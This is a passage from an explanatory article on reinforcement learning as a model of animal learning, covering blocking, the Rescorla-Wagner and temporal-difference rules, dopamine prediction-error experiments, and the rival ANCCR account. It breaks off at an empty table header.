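# Reward maximisation as a model of learning in brains: dopamine, evolution and lifetime learning

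## Reward, value and two timescales of learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how an agent, such as a program or a robot, can improve its behaviour by trial and error. The agent receives numbers called rewards and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Many of the field's basic ideas came from experiments on animals. In the 1990s, neuroscientists in turn noticed that the activity of cells releasing the chemical dopamine closely resembles a quantity used in one of these algorithms, and many researchers now describe animals as reinforcement learners. Whether the description fits depends partly on what one means by reward, a word that people use for several different things.

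### From satisfaction to surprise

Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, drew a general law, the law of effect, from experiments such as those on cats that had to work out how to escape from a box and reach food. Under this law, an animal's responses to a situation become more firmly connected with it, and so more likely to recur, when satisfaction closely follows them. Responses followed by discomfort become less likely. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly to turn a button if this opened the door after one second, but almost certainly never to form the habit if the delay was five hundred seconds.

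Thorndike defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. His law of effect concerns what follows a response, and does not require the cat to foresee the food or aim to get as much of it as possible.

Unlike Thorndike, who had studied actions, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied signals. If a tone regularly comes before food, a dog begins to salivate at the tone. If the tone then keeps coming without food, the salivation fades, which psychologists call extinction. In this arrangement, known as Pavlovian or classical conditioning, neither the tone nor the food depends on what the dog does. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives the example of a pigeon that sees a key light up before each delivery of food. The pigeon starts pecking the key, even though the food arrives whether it pecks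 or not.

*Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) reported experiments showing that animals do not always connect a cue with an outcome that occurs close to it, contrary to what psychologists had long assumed. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food, and from time to time a three-minute cue came on and ended in a brief electric shock. Rats that had learned that the cue predicted a shock pressed less while it was on. Kamin therefore measured learning by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total for the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means that the cue had no effect, and a ratio near zero means that the rat almost stopped pressing during the cue.

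One group of rats had 16 trials in which a noise preceded the shock, then eight in which the noise and a light came on together. Another group had only the eight trials with both. When Kamin tested the light alone, the rats without earlier training had a median ratio of 0.05, so they had learned to fear it. The rats trained on the noise first had a ratio of 0.45, about the same as rats that had never experienced the light with a shock (0.44). The first two groups had both experienced the light with the shock eight times, but in the group trained on the noise first, learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light. This effect is now called blocking. Shock is a punishment, but Kamin mentions that a colleague, H. M. Jenkins, had found very similar results in pigeons working for food.

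The rats had noticed the light, contrary to Kamin's first suspicion. Across 153 animals, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 on the first trial with the light added, before that trial's shock arrived. Kamin also found that he could remove the block by making the shock four times stronger when he added the light to the noise. The rats then learned about the light (0.14). A strong shock from the start did not have this effect (0.36), so the effect depended on the change in strength. Kamin suggested that an outcome produces learning only if it surprises the animal.

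Blocking alone does not show whether a well-predicted outcome becomes less effective at producing learning or a redundant cue becomes harder to learn about. Pearce and Hall (1980) stressed that the effectiveness of the cue, the outcome or both depends on more than their physical intensity. The most influential account attributed blocking to a change in the outcome's effectiveness.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

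In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned surprise into arithmetic. In a slightly simplified form, each cue has a weight *w*, which starts at zero, and the animal's prediction is the sum of the weights of all the cues present. After the outcome, the weight of every cue that was present changes by

Δ*w* = η × (*r* − *r̂*)

Here *r* is the reward received, *r̂* is the predicted reward, and η (eta) is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference in the brackets is the prediction error. The weights of cues that were present rise when the animal gets more reward than it predicted and fall when it gets less, while the weights of absent cues stay the same.

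Suppose a rat has heard a tone before food so often that the tone's weight has reached 1, the value of one food pellet. The learning rate is 0.2. A light with a weight of 0 now comes on with the tone. The prediction is 1 + 0 = 1 and one pellet arrives, so the error is 0. The light's weight changes by 0.2 × 0 = 0, and it stays at 0 however many times the trial is repeated.

A rat without the earlier training starts with the tone and the light both at a weight of 0. Its first error is 1, so each weight rises by 0.2. On the next trial the prediction is 0.4 and the error is 0.6, so each weight rises by 0.12 to 0.32. After eight trials the light's weight is about 0.49. If the trained rat got two pellets instead of one when the light first appeared, its error would be 1 and the light's weight would rise by 0.2, as the stronger shock restored learning in Kamin's rats.

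The rule also makes a less obvious prediction, which is a stronger test than explaining results already known. Suppose a rat is trained on the tone alone and on the light alone until each has a weight of 1, and the two are then presented together with a single pellet. The prediction is 2, the error is −1, and both weights should fall, even though the rat still gets food on every trial. Rescorla reported in 1970 that responding does fall after this procedure, an effect called overexpectation. A theory in which each pairing strengthens a connection cannot explain this drop.

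The rule also fails to explain why an animal that has met a cue many times with no consequence is later slow to learn that the cue predicts food. Under the rule, those early trials should have had no effect, because the animal predicted nothing and got nothing. It also treats a trial as a single moment, so it leaves out when in the trial the food comes. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) lists both faults and adds a more basic difficulty from the work of Edward Tolman and others, which is that animals learn about their surroundings even without reward. Errors in predicting reward therefore cannot drive all learning, though they may drive much of it.

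### One rat, one pellet

The pellet is a rewarding object, but a learning rule does not work on the pellet itself. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues follow the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz in separating rewards, which are objects or events that bring an animal back for more, from reward signals, which neurons produce. Reward in computer science corresponds to the reward signal, the internal quantity that the learning rule treats as good or bad.

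The same pellet can produce a strong reward signal in a hungry rat and a weak one in a rat that has just eaten. A reward function is the rule that turns the state of the body and the world into that signal. Textbook diagrams usually show reward coming to the agent from its environment, which Singh and colleagues point out is misleading for animals. The rat's own stomach and the circuits that register sweetness are part of the environment for the learning system in its brain.

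Value is a prediction. Suppose the rat turns into a corridor that leads to the pellet. It has eaten nothing yet, but its prospects have improved, and the value of being in the corridor is the total reward it can expect from there on. Later reward usually counts for less. In the standard formula

*V* = expected value of (*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …)

the subscripts count steps into the future and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a pellet worth 1 that lies three steps away adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the value of the present position. One way to make sense of this is to imagine that the rat has a one-in-ten chance of dying at each step: 0.73 is then the chance that it lives to eat the pellet. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts only the immediate outcome, and temporal-difference (TD) learning extends it to this longer horizon by updating each prediction from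 the reward received and the next prediction.

Fitness is reproductive success. Eating pellets usually helps a rat survive and breed, but a rat can keep eating when food no longer benefits it, and every mouthful may still produce a reward signal.

A learner's policy determines which action it takes in each situation, such as turning left at a junction when hungry. In reinforcement learning, the best policy is roughly the one that brings the largest expected total reward over the agent's lifetime. Real agents approach it to varying degrees.

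Some rewards work without any learning. The taste of a food pellet is a primary reward because rats inherit the machinery that makes it rewarding. The click of the feeder is not rewarding to a newborn rat, but after enough pairings with food it becomes a secondary reward and can reinforce other behaviour. It keeps this effect only if food continues to follow the click at least some of the time.

Psychologists once hoped to derive every motive from a few bodily needs in this way, but they had trouble explaining exploration. Singh and colleagues review evidence that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to explore one. Children explore too soon after birth to have learned that it leads to food, and the appeal of exploring does not fade as that of a secondary reward does. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards,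 which come from activities with no immediate biological benefit, are also primary rewards.

An animal can use what it has learned about rewards to choose actions in more than one way. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for pellets, and the experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it wants no more. A moderately trained rat immediately presses much less. It behaves as though it can work out that the lever leads to pellets and that pellets are now worth little. This is model-based learning, in which the animal chooses by using a model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions. A rat with very long training keeps pressing for a while. We would expect this from model-free learning, in which the animal chooses by stored values, and the value stored for pressing changes only when the rat presses again and finds out what it gets.

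### Where the learning happens, and what it starts from

Most of the dopamine neurons relevant here lie in the midbrain, in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the neighbouring substantia nigra. Their main target is the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that is involved in learning values and selecting actions. VTA neurons project to the cortex and to the lower front part of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, while substantia nigra neurons project mostly to the upper striatum.

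The anatomy suggests how a brain could carry out a rule like Rescorla and Wagner's. According to *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, fibres from the cortex carry a description of the present situation to the striatum, the strengths of their connections act as the weights, and dopamine supplies the error that changes those weights. Damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens impairs Pavlovian learning, but that alone does not establish what the dopamine does.

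A rat inherits its primary rewards, the rules by which it learns, and a stock of ready-made responses. Natural selection shaped these over many generations, as rats whose inherited nervous systems led them to leave more offspring passed those systems on. Within one lifetime, learning then adjusts the individual's behaviour, such as which corridor it takes and which sounds it approaches. Selection works through differences in offspring, so it cannot store where a particular rat found its pellet. The rat learns this from reward signals, none of which measures its number of descendants. Singh and colleagues formalise this arrangement by treating the reward function as something that selection can tune for the fitness of the animal that learns from it.

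This tuning need not be exact. Thorndike had already warned that what satisfies an animal does not always favour its life or its species. He remarked that "Nature's adaptations are too crude" and gave overeating and alcoholic intoxication as examples in people.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Saying that animals are reinforcement learners can mean that their brains use a reinforcement learning algorithm, that dopamine carries the algorithm's error term, or that animals maximise reward. People often treat these claims as interchangeable, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

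The claim that brains use such an algorithm is about computation. Blocking and overexpectation support it, and psychologists had found both before anyone linked dopamine to prediction errors. The claim could be true even if another chemical, or a pattern of activity across many cells, carried the error, and even if the same brain also learned in other ways. The resemblance between computer scientists' algorithms and animal learning does not establish that brains use such an algorithm. Singh and colleagues state that their computational framework, though it borrows from biology, is not a theory of biological reinforcement learning.

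Testing the claim that dopamine serves a reinforcement learning algorithm requires both recording from neurons and switching them on and off. Recordings could show that dopamine tracks the difference between actual and predicted reward (the reward prediction error), but the brain might use that signal mainly for something else, such as invigorating movement, and learn values another way.

Maximisation is a claim about what behaviour achieves or, on a stronger reading, what the animal aims at. It could hold without any learning if selection had given a species fixed reflexes that happened to collect as much reward as its surroundings offered. It can also fail in an animal that learns by exactly the right rule. The pigeon pecking at its lit key has learned to predict food, but the pecking gains it nothing. A rat may settle on the first corridor where it finds reward and never discover the better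 one beyond it. A pellet, a reward signal and a long-run sum of discounted signals are also different quantities, so an animal could do well on one and badly on another.

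## The prediction error that dopamine neurons appear to signal

Unlike the Rescorla-Wagner rule, temporal-difference (TD) learning can handle a delay between a cue and its reward. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought the method into psychology in the early 1980s. TD learning computes an error at every moment and uses it to correct the prediction made just before.

### An error at every moment

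The method relies on a property of value: the value of a situation must equal the reward that comes now plus the discounted value of whatever situation comes next. An animal that is still learning usually has predictions that break this equality, and the TD error is the size of the mismatch:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(current)

Here δ (delta) is the error, *r* and γ are the reward signal and the discount factor as before, and *V*(current) and *V*(next) are the learned values of the present situation and the one after it. The learner then changes the value of the present situation by a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate η:

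change in *V*(current) = η × δ

If nothing of value follows the reward, *V*(next) is 0 and the error becomes *r* − *V*(current), which is the Rescorla-Wagner error.

An animal can compute the TD error from just two neighbouring moments, so it can correct its predictions without a long wait. To check a prediction of all future reward directly, it would have to wait for the last reward and remember which of its earlier predictions needed changing. The drawback of the TD error is that the animal corrects one guess using another, and early in training both may be wrong. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), which made the link between TD learning and dopamine famous, notes that the predictions still converge on the true values under certain conditions.

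Suppose a light comes on, a short delay follows, and then the animal gets a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 1, so later reward counts in full. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so we can keep the value of waiting for it at 0. The values of the light and the delay also start at 0, but they can change.

An error can occur when the light comes on, when the delay begins and when the reward arrives. On trial 1 the animal predicts nothing, so the only error is 1, when the reward arrives. This raises the value of the delay from 0 to 0.5. On trial 2 the predicted reward therefore rises by 0.5 when the delay begins, and the reward is 0.5 better than predicted, so both errors are 0.5. The error at the delay raises the value of the light to 0.25, and the error at the reward raises the value of the delay to 0.75. On trial 3 the light produces an error for the first time.

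| Trial | Error at the cue | Error at the delay | Error at the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward omitted after learning | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With no discounting, the errors on each rewarded trial add up to 1 throughout learning, as the error moves from the reward to the cue, a light. The error at the light remains because the animal cannot predict when the light will come on. If a sound reliably came before the light, the error would move to the sound.

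If the reward fails to arrive after long training, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the value of the delay drops to 0.5. Suppose the reward comes back on the next trial. The light still produces an error of 1, because its value has not changed yet. The delay then produces an error of −0.5, and the reward produces an error of 0.5.

### A monkey, a light and a drop of juice

By the 1990s neuroscientists had several reasons to connect dopamine with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on the neurons that receive it. Rats with implanted electrodes press bars to stimulate pathways associated with dopamine neurons, often in preference to food or sex. Drugs that block dopamine receptors make rats slower to learn to press a bar for a food pellet. This evidence implicated dopamine in learning from reward, but researchers had to record from single neurons in awake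 monkeys to see what the neurons were doing from one moment to the next.

In one task that Schultz and colleagues describe, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey had learned to reach for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired a burst at the light and did not respond to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired a burst at the light, then fell below their usual firing rate when the juice would have come. These three patterns match the errors in the example on trial 1, in the limit and on the trial without reward, respectively. Each response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons.

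The fall in firing came more than a second after the light, and nothing happened in between that could have triggered it. The monkey's brain must therefore have kept track of when the juice was due.

To reproduce this timing, Schultz and colleagues assumed that a cue produces a series of internal signals, one for each moment after it appears, each with its own weight. In their simulation, cues came on at steps 10 and 20, and a reward arrived at step 60. Over many trials the error moved to the earlier cue, and skipping one reward produced a large negative error. They acknowledged that there was almost no evidence on how a brain represents a cue over such a delay. The recordings they showed came only from before and after learning, so they do not establish that the neurons' response moves through the delay as the error does in the table.

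Changing when the juice arrives exposes a weakness in this assumption. When it came half a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again. Their firing also dipped at the usual time if the juice was late, but not if it was early. In the simplest version of the model, early juice leaves the prediction for the usual time in place, so the error at that time should be negative. The missing dip suggests that the monkey stopped expecting juice once it had received some. A model can reproduce this only if its state representation (the learner's internal description of its present situation) includes more than the time since the light.

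Besides reward, the neurons also responded to new things that caught the monkey's attention, although for most of these the response faded after a few presentations. They did not show the same bursts when the monkey felt a puff of air on its hand or tasted salty water. They responded in much the same way to juice and to a small piece of apple, as we would expect from a signal that carries only how much better or worse things have become.

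If dopamine carries an error term, the size of its responses should also match the size of the error. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps, in which the chance of reward rose towards the end. The responses of monkeys' dopamine neurons closely followed the difference between the discounted sum of future rewards and the earlier prediction. Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015), in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, found that dopamine neurons subtract expected reward from actual reward. Reducing the response by some fraction would also weaken the response to expected rewards, but it would not match the formula.

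Estimates of how many neurons show the pattern depend on the test. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* compares each neuron's firing in rats during the first five trials after a change in reward with its firing during the last five. Of 44 neurons, 13 changed significantly when the rats got an unexpected reward, and only 7 when an expected reward did not arrive. As a group, the neurons shifted in the direction expected of a prediction error in both cases, so some may have changed too little for a test on so few trials to detect.

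Dudhabhate and Costa say the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Researchers have found it in several species and tasks, using different ways of measuring dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa also point out that dopamine signals mostly fit a simple TD model when such a model could solve the animal's task. Many of the replications therefore did not test the theory where it was most likely to fail.

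### Value or the change in value

In simple experiments, a dopamine burst at a cue could reflect either a prediction error or value, because when the light comes on, the monkey's expected reward has just increased and is now high. The question became more pressing when researchers found that dopamine in the striatum can rise slowly over several seconds as an animal approaches a reward. Some of them concluded that dopamine represents value itself.

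*A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (Kim, Malik and colleagues, 2019) separated value from its rate of change by teleporting mice in virtual reality. Each mouse stood or ran on a wheel with its head fixed, while a display showed a corridor moving past at a constant speed, regardless of how the mouse ran. At the end of the corridor, the mouse received a drop of water. An optic fibre in the ventral striatum measured calcium in the axons of dopamine neurons, which indicates how active they are.

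On some trials the scene suddenly jumped forward, by a long or short distance, to a point 70% of the way along the track. Suppose that point has a value of 0.6, and the long jump starts from a point worth 0.2 and the short jump from one worth 0.5. If dopamine tracks value, it should step up to the same level after both jumps and then keep climbing. If it tracks the TD error, it should show a brief burst of about 0.4 after the long jump and 0.1 after the short one.

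The 11 mice in this experiment showed brief bursts in the dopamine signal. After a long jump, the signal peaked at 2.25 times its highest level on an ordinary run, and after a short jump, at 1.35 times. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory at Harvard ran the experiment, says in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that moving mice backwards produced brief drops in dopamine.

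On other trials the scene froze for five seconds at the 70% mark. The signal fell to its baseline and then rose sharply when the scene started moving again. The distance to the water had not changed during the pause, so a signal of value should have stayed high. Kim and colleagues concede this result is ambiguous, because a mouse might have concluded that the trial was over.

Changing the speed of the corridor avoids this problem. The signal reached a higher level than usual at double speed and a lower level at half speed. The mice were approaching the same water through the same places, so the value of each place should have been about the same, but value rose faster when the corridor moved faster. Movement is unlikely to have caused these effects, because the mice's own running speed did not predict the size of the signal, and mice with a fluorescent protein that does not respond to calcium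 showed none of them.

Kim and colleagues also fitted both accounts to the data, and the TD error fitted much better on the trials with jumps and changes of speed. Both fitted about equally well on ordinary runs, so recording more of those runs could not have settled the question.

### Turning the neurons on and off

To test whether the dopamine signal causes learning, researchers had to create or remove it at the right moment without disturbing other cells. Optogenetics made this possible. Researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, often using a virus. Depending on the protein, light from an implanted optic fibre then makes the neurons fire or stops them from firing.

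Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues used blocking as their test in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013). If blocking occurs because a fully predicted reward produces no prediction error, and dopamine signals such errors, then an artificial burst of dopamine at the time of reward should make rats learn about the added cue.

The rats first learned that they could get sugar water from a port during a 30-second sound. After 14 or 15 sessions, the researchers paired the sound with a flashing light for four days. They then presented the light alone, without any sugar water, and measured how much more time the rats spent in the port during the light than just before it.

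All the rats received the same training but differed in dopamine stimulation. In the main group, each delivery of sugar water during the four days with the light came with one second of laser pulses, at 20 per second, which activated dopamine neurons in the VTA. One control group received the stimulation between trials. Another received the laser pulses with the sugar water but lacked the gene that makes the neurons respond to the laser.

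On the first test trial, the rats in the main group spent more time in the port during the light than the rats in either control group. The stimulation had undone the blocking, but the same stimulation between trials did not, so its timing mattered.

The difference was less clear over all three test trials together (*p* = 0.055). Steinberg and colleagues had confirmed in a preliminary experiment without stimulation that the training produced blocking. In that experiment, however, the difference between blocked and control rats was clear over three trials but not on the first. The evidence that dopamine undid blocking therefore comes largely from one trial per rat.

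A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Rats learned to expect sugar water after a sound, and the researchers then replaced the sugar water with plain water. The control rats soon went to the port less, but rats that received three seconds of dopamine stimulation with the water largely kept going. The stimulation also slowed the decline in a later experiment, in which the rats got nothing to drink. The rats that had received it still responded more the next day, when there was no stimulation, so it had not simply made them more active at the time. But it did not keep their responses at the original level. The artificial burst may have been too weak to cancel the natural dip in dopamine, or other parts of the brain may also help to suppress a habit that is no longer rewarded.

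Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation made the sugar water itself more attractive. They paired stimulation with one of two flavours that rats liked equally, and the rats' preferences did not change. It is harder to rule out that the stimulation acted as an additional reward, which the rats learned to associate with the light, because rats will work for such stimulation on its own. Steinberg and colleagues reply that if rats computed a separate error for each reward and its cue, blocking should not occur in the first place.

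One second of stimulation is also longer than the natural signal, which lasts about 200 milliseconds after an unexpectedly good event. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) imitated this shorter burst in mice and found that it was enough to reinforce an action.

A pause in dopamine firing is a better test than a burst, because a burst might promote learning just by marking an event as new or important, whereas a negative error should make the animal lower its prediction. *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors* (Chang, Esber and colleagues, 2016) tested this in rats with a modified version of the overexpectation procedure, in which animals normally learn to expect less although they still get food. Briefly silencing dopamine neurons at the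 time of reward had the same effect as a natural negative error. Together with the results on blocking, this suggests that dopamine can drive learning that raises predictions as well as learning that lowers them.

It is less clear what the animals learn. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning how events were related. The cues before the stimulation did not become valuable in themselves, as they should have if dopamine adds value to whatever came before it. Instead, the rats learned which events followed the cues, even when those events were other cues with no value. Steinberg's rats may also have gone to the port because they had learned that the light meant sugar water, without storing any value for the light itself.

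### A circuit that subtracts

In 1997, Schultz and colleagues assumed that dopamine neurons receive the change in value ready-made and only add the reward to it. They did not know how the brain computes that change. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) found that the connection from the striatum back to the dopamine neurons can compute it.

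Most neurons in the striatum are either D1 or D2 neurons, which carry different dopamine receptors. Natural rewards cause learning in many parts of the brain at once, which would make the role of these neurons hard to isolate. Campbell and colleagues therefore replaced the reward with a laser that stimulated dopamine axons in the lateral nucleus accumbens of mice. They adjusted the laser for each mouse, using the response to a drop of water as a guide.

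One odour preceded the stimulation on 75% of trials, and another never did. During training, dopamine began to rise after the first odour and to dip when the stimulation did not follow. The response to the stimulation itself became smaller when the mouse could expect it. These changes resemble those that Schultz and colleagues described, although the mouse received no reward other than dopamine for learning about the odour. However, the rise and the dip were only about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water.

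The D1 neurons had changed as well. They responded more and more to the odour that preceded the stimulation, and on trials without stimulation they remained more active after that odour than after the other. They did not respond directly to the dopamine. A value signal should behave this way because value reflects what an animal expects, not what it has just received. The D2 neurons showed no such change.

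Campbell and colleagues then stimulated D1 neurons directly, in mice that had received no training on the task. The response of the dopamine neurons came in stages:

1. When the D1 neurons began to fire, the dopamine neurons produced a burst, which peaked within 50 to 100 milliseconds.
2. Inhibition followed after a delay. If the D1 neurons continued to fire at a steady rate, this inhibition slightly outweighed the new excitation, and dopamine settled just below its baseline.
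3. When the D1 neurons stopped, the excitation ended first. The remaining inhibition produced a dip in dopamine.

To see why this amounts to subtraction, suppose that each unit of D1 activity raises dopamine by 0.9 immediately and lowers it by 1 a step later. If D1 activity over five steps is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, then dopamine changes by 0, 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, −1. If we treat D1 activity as value, these changes equal γ*V*(next) − *V*(current) with γ at 0.9. The delayed inhibition supplies the earlier value, so the dopamine neurons don't need to store it.

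The researchers tried seven patterns of stimulation, including steady trains of pulses and gradual ramps. When they slowly increased the stimulation, dopamine rose only a little, then fell sharply when the stimulation stopped. When they started with strong stimulation and slowly reduced it, dopamine rose in a burst and then dipped for a long time. A model with a single TD step predicted dopamine release well on data not used to fit it (R² = 0.81). More complicated models did no better, and a model that computed only the rate of change, without discounting, did worse.

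The initial burst is surprising because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, and some connect directly to the VTA. The likely explanation is that D1 neurons also inhibit other inhibitory neurons, so the dopamine neurons are inhibited less. Campbell and colleagues have not identified the exact route, but they found that the calculation takes place somewhere between the firing of D1 neurons and the firing of dopamine neurons, since the D1 neurons only followed the pattern of the laser.

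The balance between the burst and the inhibition also determines how steeply the circuit discounts future rewards. From their recordings, Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor, γ, of 0.53 per second. An earlier study of mice found a similar figure, but another found about 0.9. At 0.53, a reward five seconds away would count for only 4% of its full value, so this part of the striatum alone could hardly explain why an animal would wait much longer than that. Neurons with different discount factors might together make an animal more patient, but this remains a hypothesis.

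These experiments relied on artificial stimulation, so the researchers also tested the circuit with natural rewards. They trained thirsty mice to expect water after an odour, then used the drug muscimol to suppress activity in the lateral nucleus accumbens. If this region supplies the prediction, suppressing it should reduce the error at the odour and increase the error at the expected water. The dopamine neurons' responses changed in both of these ways, while their response to unexpected water did not grow.

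Kauê Costa, the neuroscientist who co-wrote *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, takes the results as evidence that learning from reward does not necessarily need the brain's higher areas (Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*). But Costa says it is unclear whether the findings apply to mice behaving naturally, and because the mice were awake, other brain regions could have contributed. Campbell and colleagues also measured facial movements after the odours, but did not show that the stimulation changes what a mouse chooses. Showing this would strengthen the claim that these two types of neuron form the smallest circuit that can compute a TD error. Campbell and colleagues found that some mice developed the dopamine response to the odour without any detectable change in movement.

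*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes a task in which animals made a series of choices and dopamine rose or fell strongly depending on whether they got a reward. Stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of the outcome had no significant effect on the next choice. The data were about 20 times more likely if the stimulation had no effect on choice than if it acted like a reward. The stimulation was strong enough to affect behaviour, since it made the animals start the next trial sooner. In this task, at least, an artificial dopamine signal did not teach the animals which option to choose.

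The circuit is also compatible with more than one theory. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to its possible causes, told Mesa that the new findings do not completely rule out his rival account. Uchida, who led the work with Campbell, does not claim that all learning from reward depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine.

Even if the circuit works as Campbell and colleagues propose, it provides only the part of the TD error that compares values. The formula also includes the reward signal, *r*, which the laser replaced in the odour training. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton who considers the study strong support for the prediction error theory, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines the value of a reward.

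## Rival accounts: looking back for causes and setting the learning rate

A TD learner starts from a cue and learns what to expect after it. In Namboodiri's rival account, the animal instead looks back from a reward for its cause. Animals meet many sights and sounds that lead to nothing, but few rewards, so learning only when a reward arrives could leave them less to keep track of.

### From a reward back to its cause

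Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, turned this idea into an algorithm called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), which stands for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It works in steps:

1. Every cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time.
2. When something meaningful happens, such as a reward, the animal checks how strong each cue's trace is at that moment and updates an average.
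3. The animal also keeps a running average of each trace at all times, with or without a reward. This shows how strong the trace would be by chance.
4. It subtracts the running average from the average at rewards. A positive result means that the cue comes before rewards more often than chance would explain.
5. It converts this backward-looking measure into a forecast of how often reward follows the cue, combines the two, and corrects for other causes that already explain the reward.
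6. If the result passes a threshold, the animal treats the cue as a cause of reward and learns the delay between them. The cue is now meaningful too, so the animal starts to look for causes of the cue.

*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the comparison in step 4 as a formula, which in words is

contingency = average trace of the cue at rewards − average trace of the cue at all times

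For example, let the trace be 1 if the cue occurred in the last five seconds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rat hears a tone in the five seconds before 90% of its pellets, but in 10% of all five-second periods. The tone's contingency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A fan also clicks before 90% of the pellets, but it clicks in 90% of all periods, so its contingency is 0.

Step 5 uses Bayes' rule:

P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

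If a pellet follows 5% of all periods, the forecast for the tone is 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.45. The forecast for the fan is 0.05, the same as the overall rate of pellets.

Under ANCCR, a burst of dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. In the most common experiments, this signal looks like a prediction error. In simulations by Jeong and colleagues, the ANCCR signal is high at the reward before learning and at the cue afterwards, and it dips when an expected reward does not arrive. The model also reproduces blocking, overexpectation and the learning that Steinberg and colleagues restored by stimulating dopamine neurons. None of these results is therefore evidence for one theory over the other.

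### Where the predictions differ

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in which the theories make different predictions. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens in mice.

The simplest test gave eight mice, all new to experiments, drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average, without any cue. Under TD learning, errors should be largest for the first drops and shrink a little as the mice learn that drops are common in this place. ANCCR predicts the reverse, because the response depends on memories of earlier drops and a new mouse has none. The dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need to learn that sugar water was good. The dopamine response to a drop was also stronger after a longer gap, whereas TD learning predicts a stronger response to a drop that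 comes early.

In another test, the researchers taught seven mice that sugar water came three seconds after a tone started, then lengthened the delay to nine seconds. The mice soon adjusted the timing of their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. In a TD learner, the response should shrink because a more distant reward is discounted more. At the discount factor of 0.53 per second that Campbell and colleagues estimated, six extra seconds would shrink the response to about 2% of its original size, and even a factor of 0.9 would shrink it to about half.

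TD learning also implies that learning about an early cue depends on the errors that follow it. Jeong and colleagues trained mice on two cues in a row followed by a reward, and suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. With suppression this strong, their TD simulations predicted no learned licking and a negative dopamine response to the first cue. Every mouse learned the task and showed a rise in dopamine at the first cue.

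Other tests are less damaging to TD learning. Dopamine responded to a tone long before the mice began to lick in anticipation, but a TD learner that licks only when value passes a threshold would show a lag too. Jeong and colleagues also found no gradual shift of the dopamine response back from the reward to the cue, but Uchida's laboratory had reported such a shift earlier that year.

In another test, tones came at random, so a second tone sometimes sounded while the mouse was still waiting for the reward from the first. Dopamine rose at the second tone. The TD models that Jeong and colleagues simulated predicted a dip, because they restarted at each new tone as if the first reward had been omitted. That prediction depends on the state representation, and a TD learner that could keep track of two rewards at once would not be expected to produce a dip.

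### Ten times the wait, a tenth of the pairings

The Rescorla-Wagner rule and most versions of TD learning use a learning rate that does not depend on the time between rewards. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this assumption in Namboodiri's laboratory. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone, and a drop of sugar water arrived one second after it ended. The time between trials differed across groups. Most groups trained for about an hour a day, but the group with the longest wait between trials trained for two hours. The researchers estimated from each mouse's licking when it had learned to expect the drop.

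| Wait between trials | Mice | Pairings per day | Pairings needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
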